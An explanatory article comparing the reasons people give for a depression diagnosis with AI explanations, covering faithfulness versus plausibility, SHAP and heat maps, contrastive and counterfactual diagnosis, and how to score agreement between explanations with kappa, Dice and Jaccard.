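# Do AI explanations of a diagnosis match the reasons people give?

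## How people and models explain a diagnosis

An explanation of a diagnosis is whatever a person or model gives as the reason for it, such as a sentence, a list of findings or a marked region of an image. Clinicians give such explanations to patients and colleagues, and software that diagnoses disease now produces them too. Researchers can compare the two when a person and a model explain the same case. This comparison draws on surveys of what people believe about illness and on explainable AI, the field that tries to show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output.

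### An example patient

An invented 45-year-old patient has had eight weeks of low mood, poor sleep and weight loss. The patient recently lost a job, and the patient's mother had depression. Researchers call a short written description like this a vignette, and use it so that everyone judges the same case. Suppose that a layperson, a clinician and a language model (a system like ChatGPT, which generates text) all read this vignette and conclude that the patient has depression.

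The layperson's reason, the lost job, would be a typical answer. In *Factor structure and predictors of causal beliefs about seven mental illnesses*, Tan, Tay and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,195 adults in Singapore, about 600 of whom heard a vignette of depression and rated how likely each of twelve causes was. About 99% rated at least one psychosocial cause as likely, such as stress, bereavement or childhood problems, and about 64% rated at least one biogenetic cause as likely, meaning inheritance or a chemical imbalance in the brain. The gap is somewhat inflated, because the list had four psychosocial items and only two biogenetic ones, and agreeing with an item on a list is easier than thinking of it. But the psychiatric inpatients in *What Do Patients Think about the Cause of Their Mental Disorder?*, who named causes in their own words, also stressed current strains at work and in their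 social lives.

The clinician bases the diagnosis on the symptoms and how long they have lasted. According to *Depression*, a brochure from the US National Institute of Mental Health, a diagnosis requires symptoms most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and one of them must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The current American psychiatric manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, according to a summary on the educational site Neurotorium. The vignette includes only three, so a careful clinician would call the diagnosis probable, ask about the other six, and rule out a thyroid disorder, which can cause the same symptoms. The lost job is not one of the nine symptoms, so clinicians don't base the diagnosis on it. They still consider it relevant; the World Health Organization's overview, also titled *Depression*, describes problems at work as a possible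 cause of depression.

The language model's explanation might be: "Eight weeks of low mood, insomnia and weight loss, with a recent stressor and a family history, are consistent with major depressive disorder." This includes both the clinician's reason and the layperson's, which is unsurprising because the model learned from text by both groups. It doesn't show which of the five facts, if any, the diagnosis depended on.

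### The forms of a model's explanation

A written sentence is only one of the forms in use, and the forms differ a good deal in how they come about.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colors the regions that mattered most to the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a popular way to make one. The method uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, a late stage at which the network's features still correspond to places in the picture. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software computes gradients there, which measure how much the score for a diagnosis would change if each feature changed slightly. The software then uses the gradients to weight the features and lays the result over the image. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) points out that such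 maps mainly show which regions influenced a model's output, not which characteristics of those regions did. A bright patch over a breast lump could mean that the model responded to the lump's ragged edge or to its size.

When the input is a table of facts about a patient, the explanation is usually a set of weights, one for each fact. The best-known method is SHAP, which splits a single prediction into contributions. *Interpretable Feature Selection and Hybrid Deep Learning Models for Depressive Symptoms Prediction* gives the formula as

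f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where f(x) is the model's output for this patient, E[f(X)] is its average output over all patients, and each φ is the contribution of one feature. SHAP estimates each φ by averaging how much the output changes when that feature joins different combinations of the others. Say a model puts the example patient's risk of depression at 0.80, against an average of 0.15. The difference of 0.65 might break down into 0.30 for low mood, 0.15 for sleep, 0.10 for weight loss, 0.08 for the lost job and 0.02 for the mother.

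The features a model weights most heavily can seem odd beside the reasons people give. In *An interpretable predictive model for depression risk in diabetic patients*, the most influential features were chest pain, income relative to the poverty line, sleep duration and sex. Few people asked why a diabetic patient was depressed would mention chest pain first. That doesn't make the weights wrong, since they describe the model and not the illness. *A longitudinal cohort study*, which applied SHAP to a model of depression in older patients with digestive or liver disease, warns that SHAP values reflect associations within the model and do not imply causes.

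A third approach builds the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates the probability of each clinical sign on a fixed list, and then computes the diagnosis from those probabilities alone. Ma and Gilhuijs trained such models on breast and lung images, with signs such as the shape and margin of a lesion. The predicted signs certainly affected the diagnosis. When the researchers replaced wrong signs with correct ones for lung nodules and left the second step untouched, the model's AUC for malignancy rose from 0.764 to 0.903. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

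It is less certain that a predicted sign matches its label. Ma and Gilhuijs also trained ordinary concept bottleneck models on breast masses, with radiologists' labels for the signs in at most 20% of patients. On average, these models reached an AUC of 0.819 for malignancy but only 0.585 for the signs. A model that can barely detect the signs would struggle to diagnose well from them, so the number labeled "margin" was most likely carrying other information about the image. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is motivated by the same problem, that users of these models struggle to check whether a predicted sign rests on the right visual evidence. For depression, it may be possible to get similar signals for individual symptoms without a purpose-built model. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and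 colleagues (2026) read such signals directly from a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing its output.

Written rationales are free text that justifies an answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the systems that write them by whether the prediction or the explanation comes first. Some predict first, then generate an explanation from the case and the answer. Others explain first and predict from the explanation, and others learn to produce both jointly. The order matters because a rationale that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, while one that comes before could have but did not necessarily do so.

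Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. Some explanations combine a language model with another method. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), a separate method calculates how much each input contributed, and a language model turns the result into prose.

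Written rationales are the easiest form of explanation to compare with human reasons, but they are also the easiest to read too much into. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave language models the transcripts of interviews with 555 people about stressful experiences. For each disorder, the model wrote a brief clinical rationale and then answered yes or no, and the researchers checked the answers against structured diagnostic interviews. When one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, missed a case of anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, its rationale often listed the symptoms anyway, next to remarks about how well the person was coping or how much support they had. The researchers caution against concluding that the model noticed the symptoms and discounted them, because patterns in the text it wrote are not direct evidence of how it reached its answer.

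### Plausibility and faithfulness

That caution rests on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew sharply in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Both terms were already in use, but many researchers used them loosely or measured one and reported the other. Sun's thesis and the dementia study both build on this distinction.

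The example patient shows how the two can differ. Two models could both produce the sentence "This is depression, because the patient recently lost a job".

The first model's diagnosis depends on the job loss. Deleting the job loss from the vignette changes the answer to "no depression", but deleting the symptoms doesn't change it. This kind of deletion, called ablation, is the simplest test of faithfulness. The sentence is therefore a faithful explanation of this model's diagnosis, though a clinician would still find it a poor reason to diagnose depression.

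The second model's diagnosis depends on the symptoms, and deleting the job loss doesn't change it. The same sentence is therefore an unfaithful explanation of this model's diagnosis, but the layperson, who had the same thought, finds it entirely convincing.

Plausibility depends on the reader, while faithfulness depends on the model. An explanation can be plausible in the sense that it agrees with people's own reasons or in the sense that it persuades them. Explanations usually do both, but they can do one without the other. A stated reason is one that a person or model gives when asked, and an operative reason is one that changed the diagnosis. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its stated reasons are the operative ones.

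Jacovi and Goldberg describe how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If a developer attaches a separate text generator to a model and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote, it will learn to write explanations like theirs, but nothing in its training ties those explanations to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

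They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. It's an easy rule to break. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians rate chatbot answers to patients' questions for logic, accuracy and possible harm, and described these ratings as assessments of faithfulness. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions they can't be, because the physicians saw only the answers. The ratings measure medical quality and plausibility, both of which are worth knowing. (The same study also ran ablation tests, which do bear on faithfulness.)

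An explanation can improve people's decisions without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not reflect anything the model had done.

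Jacovi and Goldberg more or less agree that no explanation is faithful by this standard. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. They therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. If a model's answer depends almost wholly on the patient's symptoms and very slightly on age, a sentence that lists only the symptoms is faithful enough for most purposes. When a model is designed to be interpretable, as concept bottlenecks are, they treat its interpretability as a claim to test too.

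### Why the comparison matters

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot with no clinician present. Afolabi and colleagues worry about wrong answers that come with a persuasive rationale. Patients are poorly equipped to catch these errors, because the rationale may be the only part of the answer they can evaluate, and they can judge only whether it sounds plausible.

A clinician can do more, but can also make a subtler mistake. Suppose the model relies on the lost job but lists the clinician's own reasons: low mood, poor sleep, weight loss, and symptoms lasting eight weeks. The clinician may well mistake this for a second opinion that confirms the symptoms, when the model would have given the same diagnosis without them.

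Developers need to know the reasons that actually produced a model's diagnosis because those reasons determine where the model will fail. Rizzo and colleagues cite the well-known case of an image classifier that recognized huskies by the snow in the background. The job-loss model has the same kind of fault. It does well on unemployed patients with depression but misses patients who have the same eight weeks of symptoms and are still at work. If the model explained its diagnoses by citing symptoms, developers would not notice the fault until they encountered such patients. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that when clinical models answered correctly, the findings they cited often had little influence on their answers. It recommends treating a model's explanation as a hypothesis about its reasoning.

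In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) proposed an early scheme for comparing human and machine explanations. In their ideal case, the human and the machine make the same statement about a patient, and that statement is true. They thought this was hard to achieve in practice because medicine often has no well-defined truth to check a diagnosis against, and because human experts tend to reason from causes while most models work from correlations. Because of this difference in reasoning, a person and a model can agree on the diagnosis, and even on the wording of the reasons, but reach it in quite different ways.

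Researchers need to test separately whether a model's reasons agree with the reasons people give and whether the model used the reasons it states. They can measure agreement by collecting stated reasons from laypeople, patients or clinicians and checking how much these overlap with the model's. To find out whether the model used a stated reason, such as the loss of a job, they have to change that detail so that the patient is employed again and see whether the diagnosis changes.

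## Three questions hidden in "why this diagnosis?"

Comparing a person's reasons with a model's makes sense only if both were answering the same question. "Why does this patient have depression?" can mean at least three things: what caused the illness (the cause question), what evidence supports the diagnosis (the evidence question), and what led a particular judge, human or machine, to reach it (the verdict question).

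For the example patient, the lost job and the mother's depression answer the cause question. Eight weeks of low mood, poor sleep and weight loss answer the evidence question. The vignette doesn't contain the answer to the verdict question, which is about whoever makes the diagnosis. A clinician might lean toward depression because the patient is a woman, or because the low mood came first in the description and shaped how the clinician read the rest. The order of the sentences didn't cause the illness and isn't evidence for it, but it could still be an operative reason for the diagnosis.

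The same fact can answer more than one question. The mother's depression is a possible cause and also weak evidence, since depression is more common in people whose parents had it. If it changed the clinician's judgment, it answers the verdict question too. So we can't tell which question a person is answering just from the facts they mention.

Work on explainable AI makes the distinction between the evidence question and the verdict question under other names. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, separates a justification, which argues that a decision is good, from an explanation of how the decision-maker actually reached it. *CheXplain* (2020), which describes a tool that helps physicians understand an AI's reading of medical images, makes much the same distinction, based on work with physicians. It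 classes five of the tool's features as justifications because they use outside information to support the AI's result. It recommends more explanation for radiologists and more justification for the physicians who refer patients to them.

Ideally, the two answers would match. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires this for critical symptoms, which are enough by themselves for a positive diagnosis. If a patient has such a symptom and the model reaches the right diagnosis without using it, clinicians may still dispute the diagnosis.

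### How a comparison goes wrong

Suppose a researcher asks a layperson and a model why a patient has depression. The layperson says, "Because they lost their job." The model answers, "Because of eight weeks of low mood, insomnia and weight loss." The two answers have no reasons in common, so any measure of overlap would be zero. But the layperson may well agree that low mood and poor sleep are the signs of depression, and the model, if asked what brought the illness on, may well name the lost job. The zero comes from the ambiguous question and isn't evidence that they disagree.

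The opposite error is harder to notice. If the layperson names the mother's depression as the cause and the model lists it as a fact that makes the diagnosis more likely, their answers seem to agree because they mention the same fact, even though they address different questions.

Clinicians mix the questions too. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) discusses a clinician's spoken explanation of a heart murmur. The evidence was the murmur's shape, which the clinician heard swell and fade. But the explanation also included calcium deposits on the aortic valve, which the clinician had not observed and which only an ultrasound scan of the heart could confirm. The deposits stiffen the valve, which produces the murmur, so the clinician had inferred a cause from its effect. A model that marks the murmur's shape on a recording would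 match only the evidence in the clinician's explanation, not the cause.

A survey in French Guiana shows how much people's answers depend on the wording of a question, even when their views stay the same. *Representations of mental health, madness, mental illness and depression* (Nacher, Van Melle and colleagues, 2026) analyzed interviews with 881 adults. When asked how one can recognize a depressed person, they mainly cited behavior, followed by appearance. When asked what can cause depression, they most often cited life events. The survey asked about depressed people in general, but there is no obvious reason why using a vignette about a particular case would remove the effect.

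A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by asking each question separately, of both the person and the model:

| Question | Wording | Answer for the example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "What do you think brought on this person's problems?" | The lost job, the mother's depression |
| Evidence | "Which facts in the description show that this is depression and not something else?" | Low mood, poor sleep and weight loss for eight weeks |
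| Verdict | "Which facts, if they had been different, would have changed your answer?" | Whichever facts the judge relied on, possibly including the patient's sex |

The cause wording uses "problems" because "What caused this person's depression?" would reveal the diagnosis to the respondent. The verdict wording only collects another stated reason. People and models may not be able to identify what changed their answer, so the researcher still has to test for that by changing the vignette.

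### What laypeople believe causes mental illness

Most of the large surveys of lay explanations ask the cause question. In the Singapore survey by Tan and colleagues, for example, each respondent heard one of seven vignettes. Interviewers asked whether, for instance, "everyday problems such as stress, family arguments, difficulties at work" could be a cause. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to endorse together, and identified four groups of causes: psychosocial, biogenetic, personality (being a nervous person, having a weak character) and physical (a virus or other infection, an allergy). Two items about supernatural causes and punishment for past wrongdoing did not form a factor strong enough to keep.

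For each group of causes, the table gives the percentage of respondents with usable answers who rated at least one cause in that group as likely or very likely.

| Vignette | Psychosocial | Biogenetic | Personality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 99 | 64 | 62 | 29 |
| Depression with suicidality | 99 | 64 | 62 | 18 |
| Schizophrenia | 98 | 72 | 60 | 19 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 90 | 66 | 60 | 39 |
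| Alcohol abuse | 96 | 52 | 56 | 11 |
| Dementia | 90 | 77 | 47 | 19 |
| Gambling disorder | 90 | 51 | 54 | 10 |

Psychosocial causes ranked first for every illness, but the results for other types of cause varied a good deal. Respondents accepted biogenetic causes most often for dementia and schizophrenia and least often for gambling and alcohol abuse. Surprisingly, 39% thought a physical cause, an infection or allergy, was likely for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Tan and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have made the handwashing in that vignette look like a response to a virus, and that the tiredness, poor appetite and bad sleep in the depression vignette led some people to think of a physical illness. If so, the evidence in the vignettes influenced people's answers about causes.

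Respondents who correctly named the illness were somewhat more likely to accept psychosocial and biogenetic causes and less likely to accept personality and physical ones. Those who had worked in mental health services were more inclined to accept biogenetic causes and less inclined to accept psychosocial ones. These differences were small, at most about a quarter of a point on scales with a maximum of two or four points.

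Huggard and O'Connor (2025) found a sharper difference between illnesses in *Public endorsement of social explanations for mental illness*. They asked 500 British and Irish adults to rate how important various causes were for four illnesses. Respondents rated violence and abuse highest for depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and anorexia, and heredity and biology highest for schizophrenia. The two surveys don't really conflict over schizophrenia, because respondents in Singapore judged whether each cause was likely and could accept all of them, whereas British and Irish respondents rated how important each one was.

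The list of causes matters too. *The development and validation of the Social Attributions for Mental Illness* (Huggard, Nearchou and O'Connor, 2025) introduced a new scale because existing ones did not distinguish between kinds of social cause. The British and Irish survey therefore asked separately about violence and abuse, life circumstances, relationship difficulties and sociopolitical turmoil. Tan and colleagues used one item on childhood problems to cover abuse, the loss of a parent and a broken home.

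People who volunteer a cause may name yet another one. In *How does the public understand the causes of mental disorders?* (2023), Huggard and O'Connor collected 1,892 Irish news articles that mentioned mental disorders and sorted the causes in them into eight categories. The most common category for eating disorders was the cultural and social environment, such as pressure about weight and appearance, rather than violence or abuse. For psychotic disorders, it was health and lifestyle rather than biology. About half of the explanations came from people's accounts of their own illness, but journalists choose which stories to print, so the articles are not a sample of public opinion.

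Beliefs also vary between countries and change over time. According to *Mental illness stigma and treatment-seeking willingness in Japan*, Japanese respondents accepted neurobiological causes of depression and schizophrenia less often than Americans did. *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018* reports that Americans' acceptance of scientific explanations for depression, such as genetics, rose by about 13 points between 1996 and 2006. An unchanged model that matched Americans' beliefs in 1996 would therefore match them less well in 2006.

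These surveys are a reasonable benchmark for a model's beliefs about causes, provided the model rates the same list for the same vignette. They can't be used to assess a model's reasons for a diagnosis, because Tan and colleagues never asked respondents which facts showed that the person was depressed. A model that cites eight weeks of low mood therefore neither agrees nor disagrees with the respondents.

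### "Why this rather than that?"

Miller argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". People often leave the foil unstated, so the listener has to guess it even when the question is clearly worded.

The right answer depends heavily on the foil. Here are some foils for the example patient:

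- Why is the patient depressed now and not a year ago? Because of the lost job. The mother's depression is no help, since it was just as true a year ago.
- Why is the patient depressed when a colleague who lost the same job is not? Perhaps because of the mother's depression. The lost job is no help here, since both of them lost it.
- Why is this depression and not ordinary sadness about losing a job? Because of the weight loss, the poor sleep and the eight weeks.
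- Why is this depression and not a thyroid disorder? The vignette doesn't settle it, and a careful clinician would order a blood test.

The first two are questions about causes and the last two are questions about evidence, so a layperson and a clinician who seem to disagree may just have different foils in mind. Lipton's rule is that a good contrastive answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. This is usually easier than giving a full explanation, because the answer can leave out whatever the two cases share.

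Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that some questions have no foil and just ask how something came about, often out of curiosity. A patient who asks "Why am I depressed?" may well want a full account. But the experiments Miller reviews suggest that contrast shapes much of what people say. In one, participants who explained why a robot belonged to a category picked out the features that set it apart from the alternatives, while those who merely described the robots listed more features.

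Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues turned the contrastive form of the evidence question into a number. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), they define the weight of a finding e, for a diagnosis h against a rival h′, as

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

The weight is positive if the finding is more common with h than with h′, and negative if less common. Suppose 40% of people with depression lose weight, compared with 5% of people with ordinary sadness over a lost job. The ratio is 8, so weight loss favors depression. If the odds of depression were 1 to 4 beforehand, multiplying them by 8 makes them 2 to 1. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want explanations to show the starting odds separately from the evidence, because people reason badly when the two are merged.

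The lost job is the most natural answer to the cause question, but on this measure it is evidence against depression when the rival explanation is sadness about losing a job. Everyone with that sadness has lost a job, while most people with depression haven't.

People also rarely expect a complete list of causes, Miller finds, and usually pick one or two. A much-studied story about a fatal car accident contains over 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people mention only a handful. They favor causes that are unusual, recent or under someone's control. When participants in experiments imagined how the accident could have been avoided, they tended to change whatever was out of the ordinary, such as the driver's unusual route home. The lost job is recent and unusual, while the mother's depression is neither, so it isn't surprising that laypeople would mention the job first.

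Selection explains part of the gap between surveys and spontaneous explanations. In Singapore, 68% of the respondents who heard the depression vignette accepted all four psychosocial causes. The 466 Irish news articles that gave any cause contained 628 explanations, or about 1.3 each. If a person names one cause and a model names five, the person has not rejected the other four. To find out whether the person disagrees with the model, a researcher has to ask about those four directly.

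It is less clear what makes one explanation seem better than another, but probability is only part of it. In a slide presentation, Miller imagines a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Pregnancy would explain all three and has a probability of 15%. The alternative is that the patient has stopped exercising (80%) and has both mononucleosis (50%) and a stomach virus (50%). If these are independent, their joint probability is 20%. Pregnancy is less probable than that but seems the better explanation because it is simpler.

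But people don't always prefer the simplest explanation. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, asked people for the single best explanation of invented events, such as an alien's fever. In one scenario, either a single disease or a particular pair of diseases could cause the fever. About 40% of participants chose the single disease and 43% chose the pair, although the pair was more complex and less probable. The researchers also compared four formal models of explanation with people's judgments. In a simpler scenario, a model that scored explanations by their causal influence on the event ranked them much as people did, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.32 for a model that picked the most probable explanation. In the scenario with the pair of diseases, no model matched people's judgments well, and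 the highest correlation was 0.22.

### Diagnosis as a counterfactual question

If people prefer explanations that would have caused the symptoms, it may be a mistake for diagnostic software to rank diseases by probability alone. Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) made this argument in *Counterfactual diagnosis* about the standard method at the time, which ranks each disease D by its posterior probability P(D | E), the probability that the patient has the disease given the findings E. But a patient can easily have a disease that isn't causing the symptoms.

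Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers, so its posterior probability is high. But it probably didn't cause these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Emphysema and the symptoms occur together mainly because they share causes, such as smoking.

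Richens and colleagues wanted a score with three properties. It should rise with the probability that the patient has the disease, it should be zero for a disease that can't cause any of the symptoms, and it should favor diseases that explain more of them. The posterior has only the first of these. They proposed two scores that have all three, and the simpler one to grasp is expected disablement, the number of symptoms that would be expected to disappear if someone cured the disease:

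expected disablement = Σ |S₊ \ S′₊| × P(S′ | E, do(D = false))

Here S₊ is the set of symptoms the patient has, S′ is one possible state of the symptoms after the imagined cure, and S′₊ is the set of symptoms still present in that state. The term |S₊ \ S′₊| counts the symptoms that have gone, and the sum runs over every possible S′. The expression do(D = false) means switching the disease off in the model while keeping everything else inferred about this patient from the findings, which is different from learning that the patient never had the disease.

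Suppose that the smoker has emphysema with probability 0.30 and angina with probability 0.20. Emphysema ranks first by posterior probability. Now suppose that curing emphysema, if the smoker has it, would remove 0.1 symptoms on average, and curing angina would remove 2. The expected disablement is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 for emphysema and 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 for angina, so angina ranks first by this measure.

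The other score, expected sufficiency, is the number of symptoms that would remain if every possible cause except the disease were removed. The two scores can differ when a patient has two diseases that would each produce the same symptom. Curing one disease would not remove the symptom, so its disablement score is low. Its sufficiency score is high because it could produce the symptom alone.

Calculating these scores requires a model of what causes what, so the researchers used a network in which risk factors lead to diseases and diseases lead to symptoms. Each disease the patient has produces a given symptom with some probability, and the symptom appears if at least one disease produces it. Doctors and epidemiologists supplied the probabilities.

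Richens and colleagues tested the rankings on 1,671 vignettes written by doctors, and 44 other doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of them. A diagnosis counted as correct if the true disease was anywhere on the doctor's list, and the algorithms had to give lists of the same length. The doctors averaged 71.4%, the posterior ranking 72.5% and expected sufficiency 77.3%, and expected disablement scored almost the same as expected sufficiency. All the rankings used the same network, so the gain over the posterior ranking came entirely from the change in ranking. That gain was only about 2.5 points when just the top-ranked disease counted. These figures are dated, and we can infer little from them about current diagnostic software, which mostly doesn't use hand-built networks of this kind.

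The counterfactual idea has lasted better, but it is easy to mistake which question it answers. It concerns the causes of the symptoms, not of the illness. For the example patient, it would measure how well depression accounts for the low mood, poor sleep and weight loss, so it is a causal version of the evidence question. The lost job and the mother's depression would enter the network as risk factors that make depression more likely, but neither score measures how much they contributed to it.

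Depression is also an awkward case for this method. We can imagine that curing angina would stop the chest pain. But psychiatrists define depression largely by its symptoms, so it isn't obvious what it would mean to cure depression and leave the low mood in place, or whether depression causes low mood the way angina causes pain.

The scores don't answer the verdict question either, although that question is also counterfactual. Richens and colleagues imagine that the patient's disease goes away and calculate whether the symptoms would go away too. The verdict question is whether the judge's diagnosis would change if the description changed.

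Richens and colleagues describe their method as closer to how clinicians reason. They may be right, and a good deal of philosophical writing supports them. But their experiment can't show it, because it compared only the diseases that the doctors and the algorithms listed, not the reasons for listing them.

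## Measuring agreement on a single case

Two diagnoses either match or don't, but reasons are harder to compare. A layperson may write "can't sleep" where a model writes "insomnia", and one may give two reasons where the other gives six. To measure how far two explanations of the same case agree, a researcher collects the reasons, sorts them into categories, checks that the sorting is reliable, and uses the number of shared categories to calculate an overlap score between 0 and 1. The score depends a good deal on the researcher's choices at these steps, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know them.

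### Collecting and coding the reasons

People should give their reasons before they see the model's. A clinician who has just read "insomnia and weight loss" in the model's explanation will probably mention both, and the researcher would then be measuring the effect of suggestion as well as agreement.

The model, too, should receive only the vignette, because it may simply repeat a clinician's reasons if it has read them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) measured how much of a clinician's diagnoses and suggested next steps reappeared in a language model's output, and compared this with what the model produced alone. As the title suggests, the clinician's input could push the model toward good or bad advice.

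People can pick reasons from a list or use their own words. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave dermatologists a list of 18 visual criteria, ten for melanoma and eight for nevus, the ordinary mole that melanoma can resemble. A list saves work because everyone uses the same terms from the start. But it suggests answers, as the lists in the surveys of causes did, and people can't give a reason that isn't on it.

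Free text avoids both problems, but someone has to code it by assigning each reason to a category. The categories can come from earlier research or from the answers themselves. In *Examining Physicians' Explanatory Reasoning in Re-Diagnosis Scenarios for Improving AI Diagnostic Systems*, Alam and Mueller (2022) drew theirs from the answers. They interviewed seven current and former physicians about changes of diagnosis and sorted the explanations into nine broad categories. With so few physicians, another sample might well have produced different categories.

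Researchers have to sort people's reasons and the model's into the same categories, wherever those categories come from. It's best to settle the categories before comparing the reasons, because a researcher who already knows the answers can choose categories that make the two sets match. Ideally, the coders also don't know whether a person or a model gave each reason. Models often write in a recognizable style, but splitting the explanations into single reasons and shuffling them makes the source harder to guess.

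### Checking that the coders agree

If two coders sort the same explanations differently, a low overlap between a person and a model may come from the coding. Researchers usually check for this by having two people code the same explanations independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of explanations on which they agree, but this can be high by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

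κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of explanations on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the proportion on which they would have agreed if each had marked explanations at random, at their usual rate for the category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 explanations of the example patient's diagnosis and mark whether each one cites the lost job and whether it cites the mother's depression.

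| | Lost job | Mother's depression |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 10 | 4 |
| Only the second coder marks it | 10 | 4 |
| Neither marks it | 40 | 90 |
| Agreement (p_o) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Expected by chance (p_e) | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.29 |

For the lost job, each coder marks half of the explanations, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. For the mother's depression, the coders agree more often, but kappa is much lower. Each marks only 6 of the 100 explanations, so they would agree on most of them just by leaving them unmarked. When one coder marks this reason, the other usually doesn't.

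*CAMS* (Garg, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) follows a common convention of calling kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels are only a rule of thumb. When kappa is low, researchers usually sharpen the category definitions and code the explanations again.

Researchers increasingly use language models as coders or judges, and can check their judgments the same way. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a human annotator and a language model each judged whether 70 quotations fully, partly or not at all supported a clinical claim. They agreed on 64 (91%), and kappa was 0.86. This is much higher than the 0.29 above, despite nearly the same raw agreement, because the answers were spread over three classes and chance agreement was only about 40%.

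Agreement can't show whether a judge is any good if every case gets the same verdict. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports that a language model and clinicians both gave a pass in all 30 paired checks for hallucination (invented content), and counts this as support for using language models as judges on a large scale. But a judge that passed everything without reading it would have agreed just as often. Chance agreement here is also 100%, so kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

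### Scoring the overlap

With the reasons coded, each explanation is a set of categories. Suppose a person and a model answer the evidence question about the example patient:

- The person cites A (the lost job), B (low mood) and C (poor sleep).
- The model cites B (low mood), C (poor sleep), D (weight loss) and E (the eight weeks).

They share two reasons, B and C. Two scores are in common use. With P for the person's set and M for the model's:

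Dice = 2 × |P ∩ M| / (|P| + |M|) = 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57

Jaccard = |P ∩ M| / |P ∪ M| = 2 / 5 = 0.40

Dice divides the number of shared reasons by the average length of the two lists, while Jaccard divides it by the number of distinct reasons in the two lists combined. For a single pair of explanations, each score can be calculated from the other, since Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice). Jaccard is lower except when both are 0 or 1, so a Jaccard score of 0.40 in one study and a Dice score of 0.57 in another can describe the same agreement.

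Dice is the same as the F1 score, which researchers use to evaluate software that extracts information from text. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's reasons that the person also gave (2 of 4), with recall, the share of the person's reasons that the model also gave (2 of 3). Reporting precision and recall separately is useful because a long list can have perfect recall and a poor Dice score. In *MHINDR*, Aggarwal, Thukral and Chatterjee (2025) used a language model to summarize the causes of distress in Reddit users' posts, and it listed 18 causes for one user. If a person had named three causes and the model's list included them all, recall would be 1 but Dice would be only 6/21, or 0.29. Asking the person and the model for the same number of reasons reduces this problem.

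The choice of categories can matter as much as the explanations. Here are the same two explanations coded with three lists:

| Categories | Shared | Dice | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost job; low mood; poor sleep; weight loss; duration | 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Lost job; low mood; physical symptoms; duration | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Symptoms; history (the lost job and the duration) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

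With the last list, the person and the model agree perfectly, although the person never mentioned weight loss and the model never mentioned the job. Coarser categories usually raise the score, but not always. Both cited low mood and poor sleep, so merging those two would leave one shared reason instead of two and lower Dice from 0.57 to 0.40.

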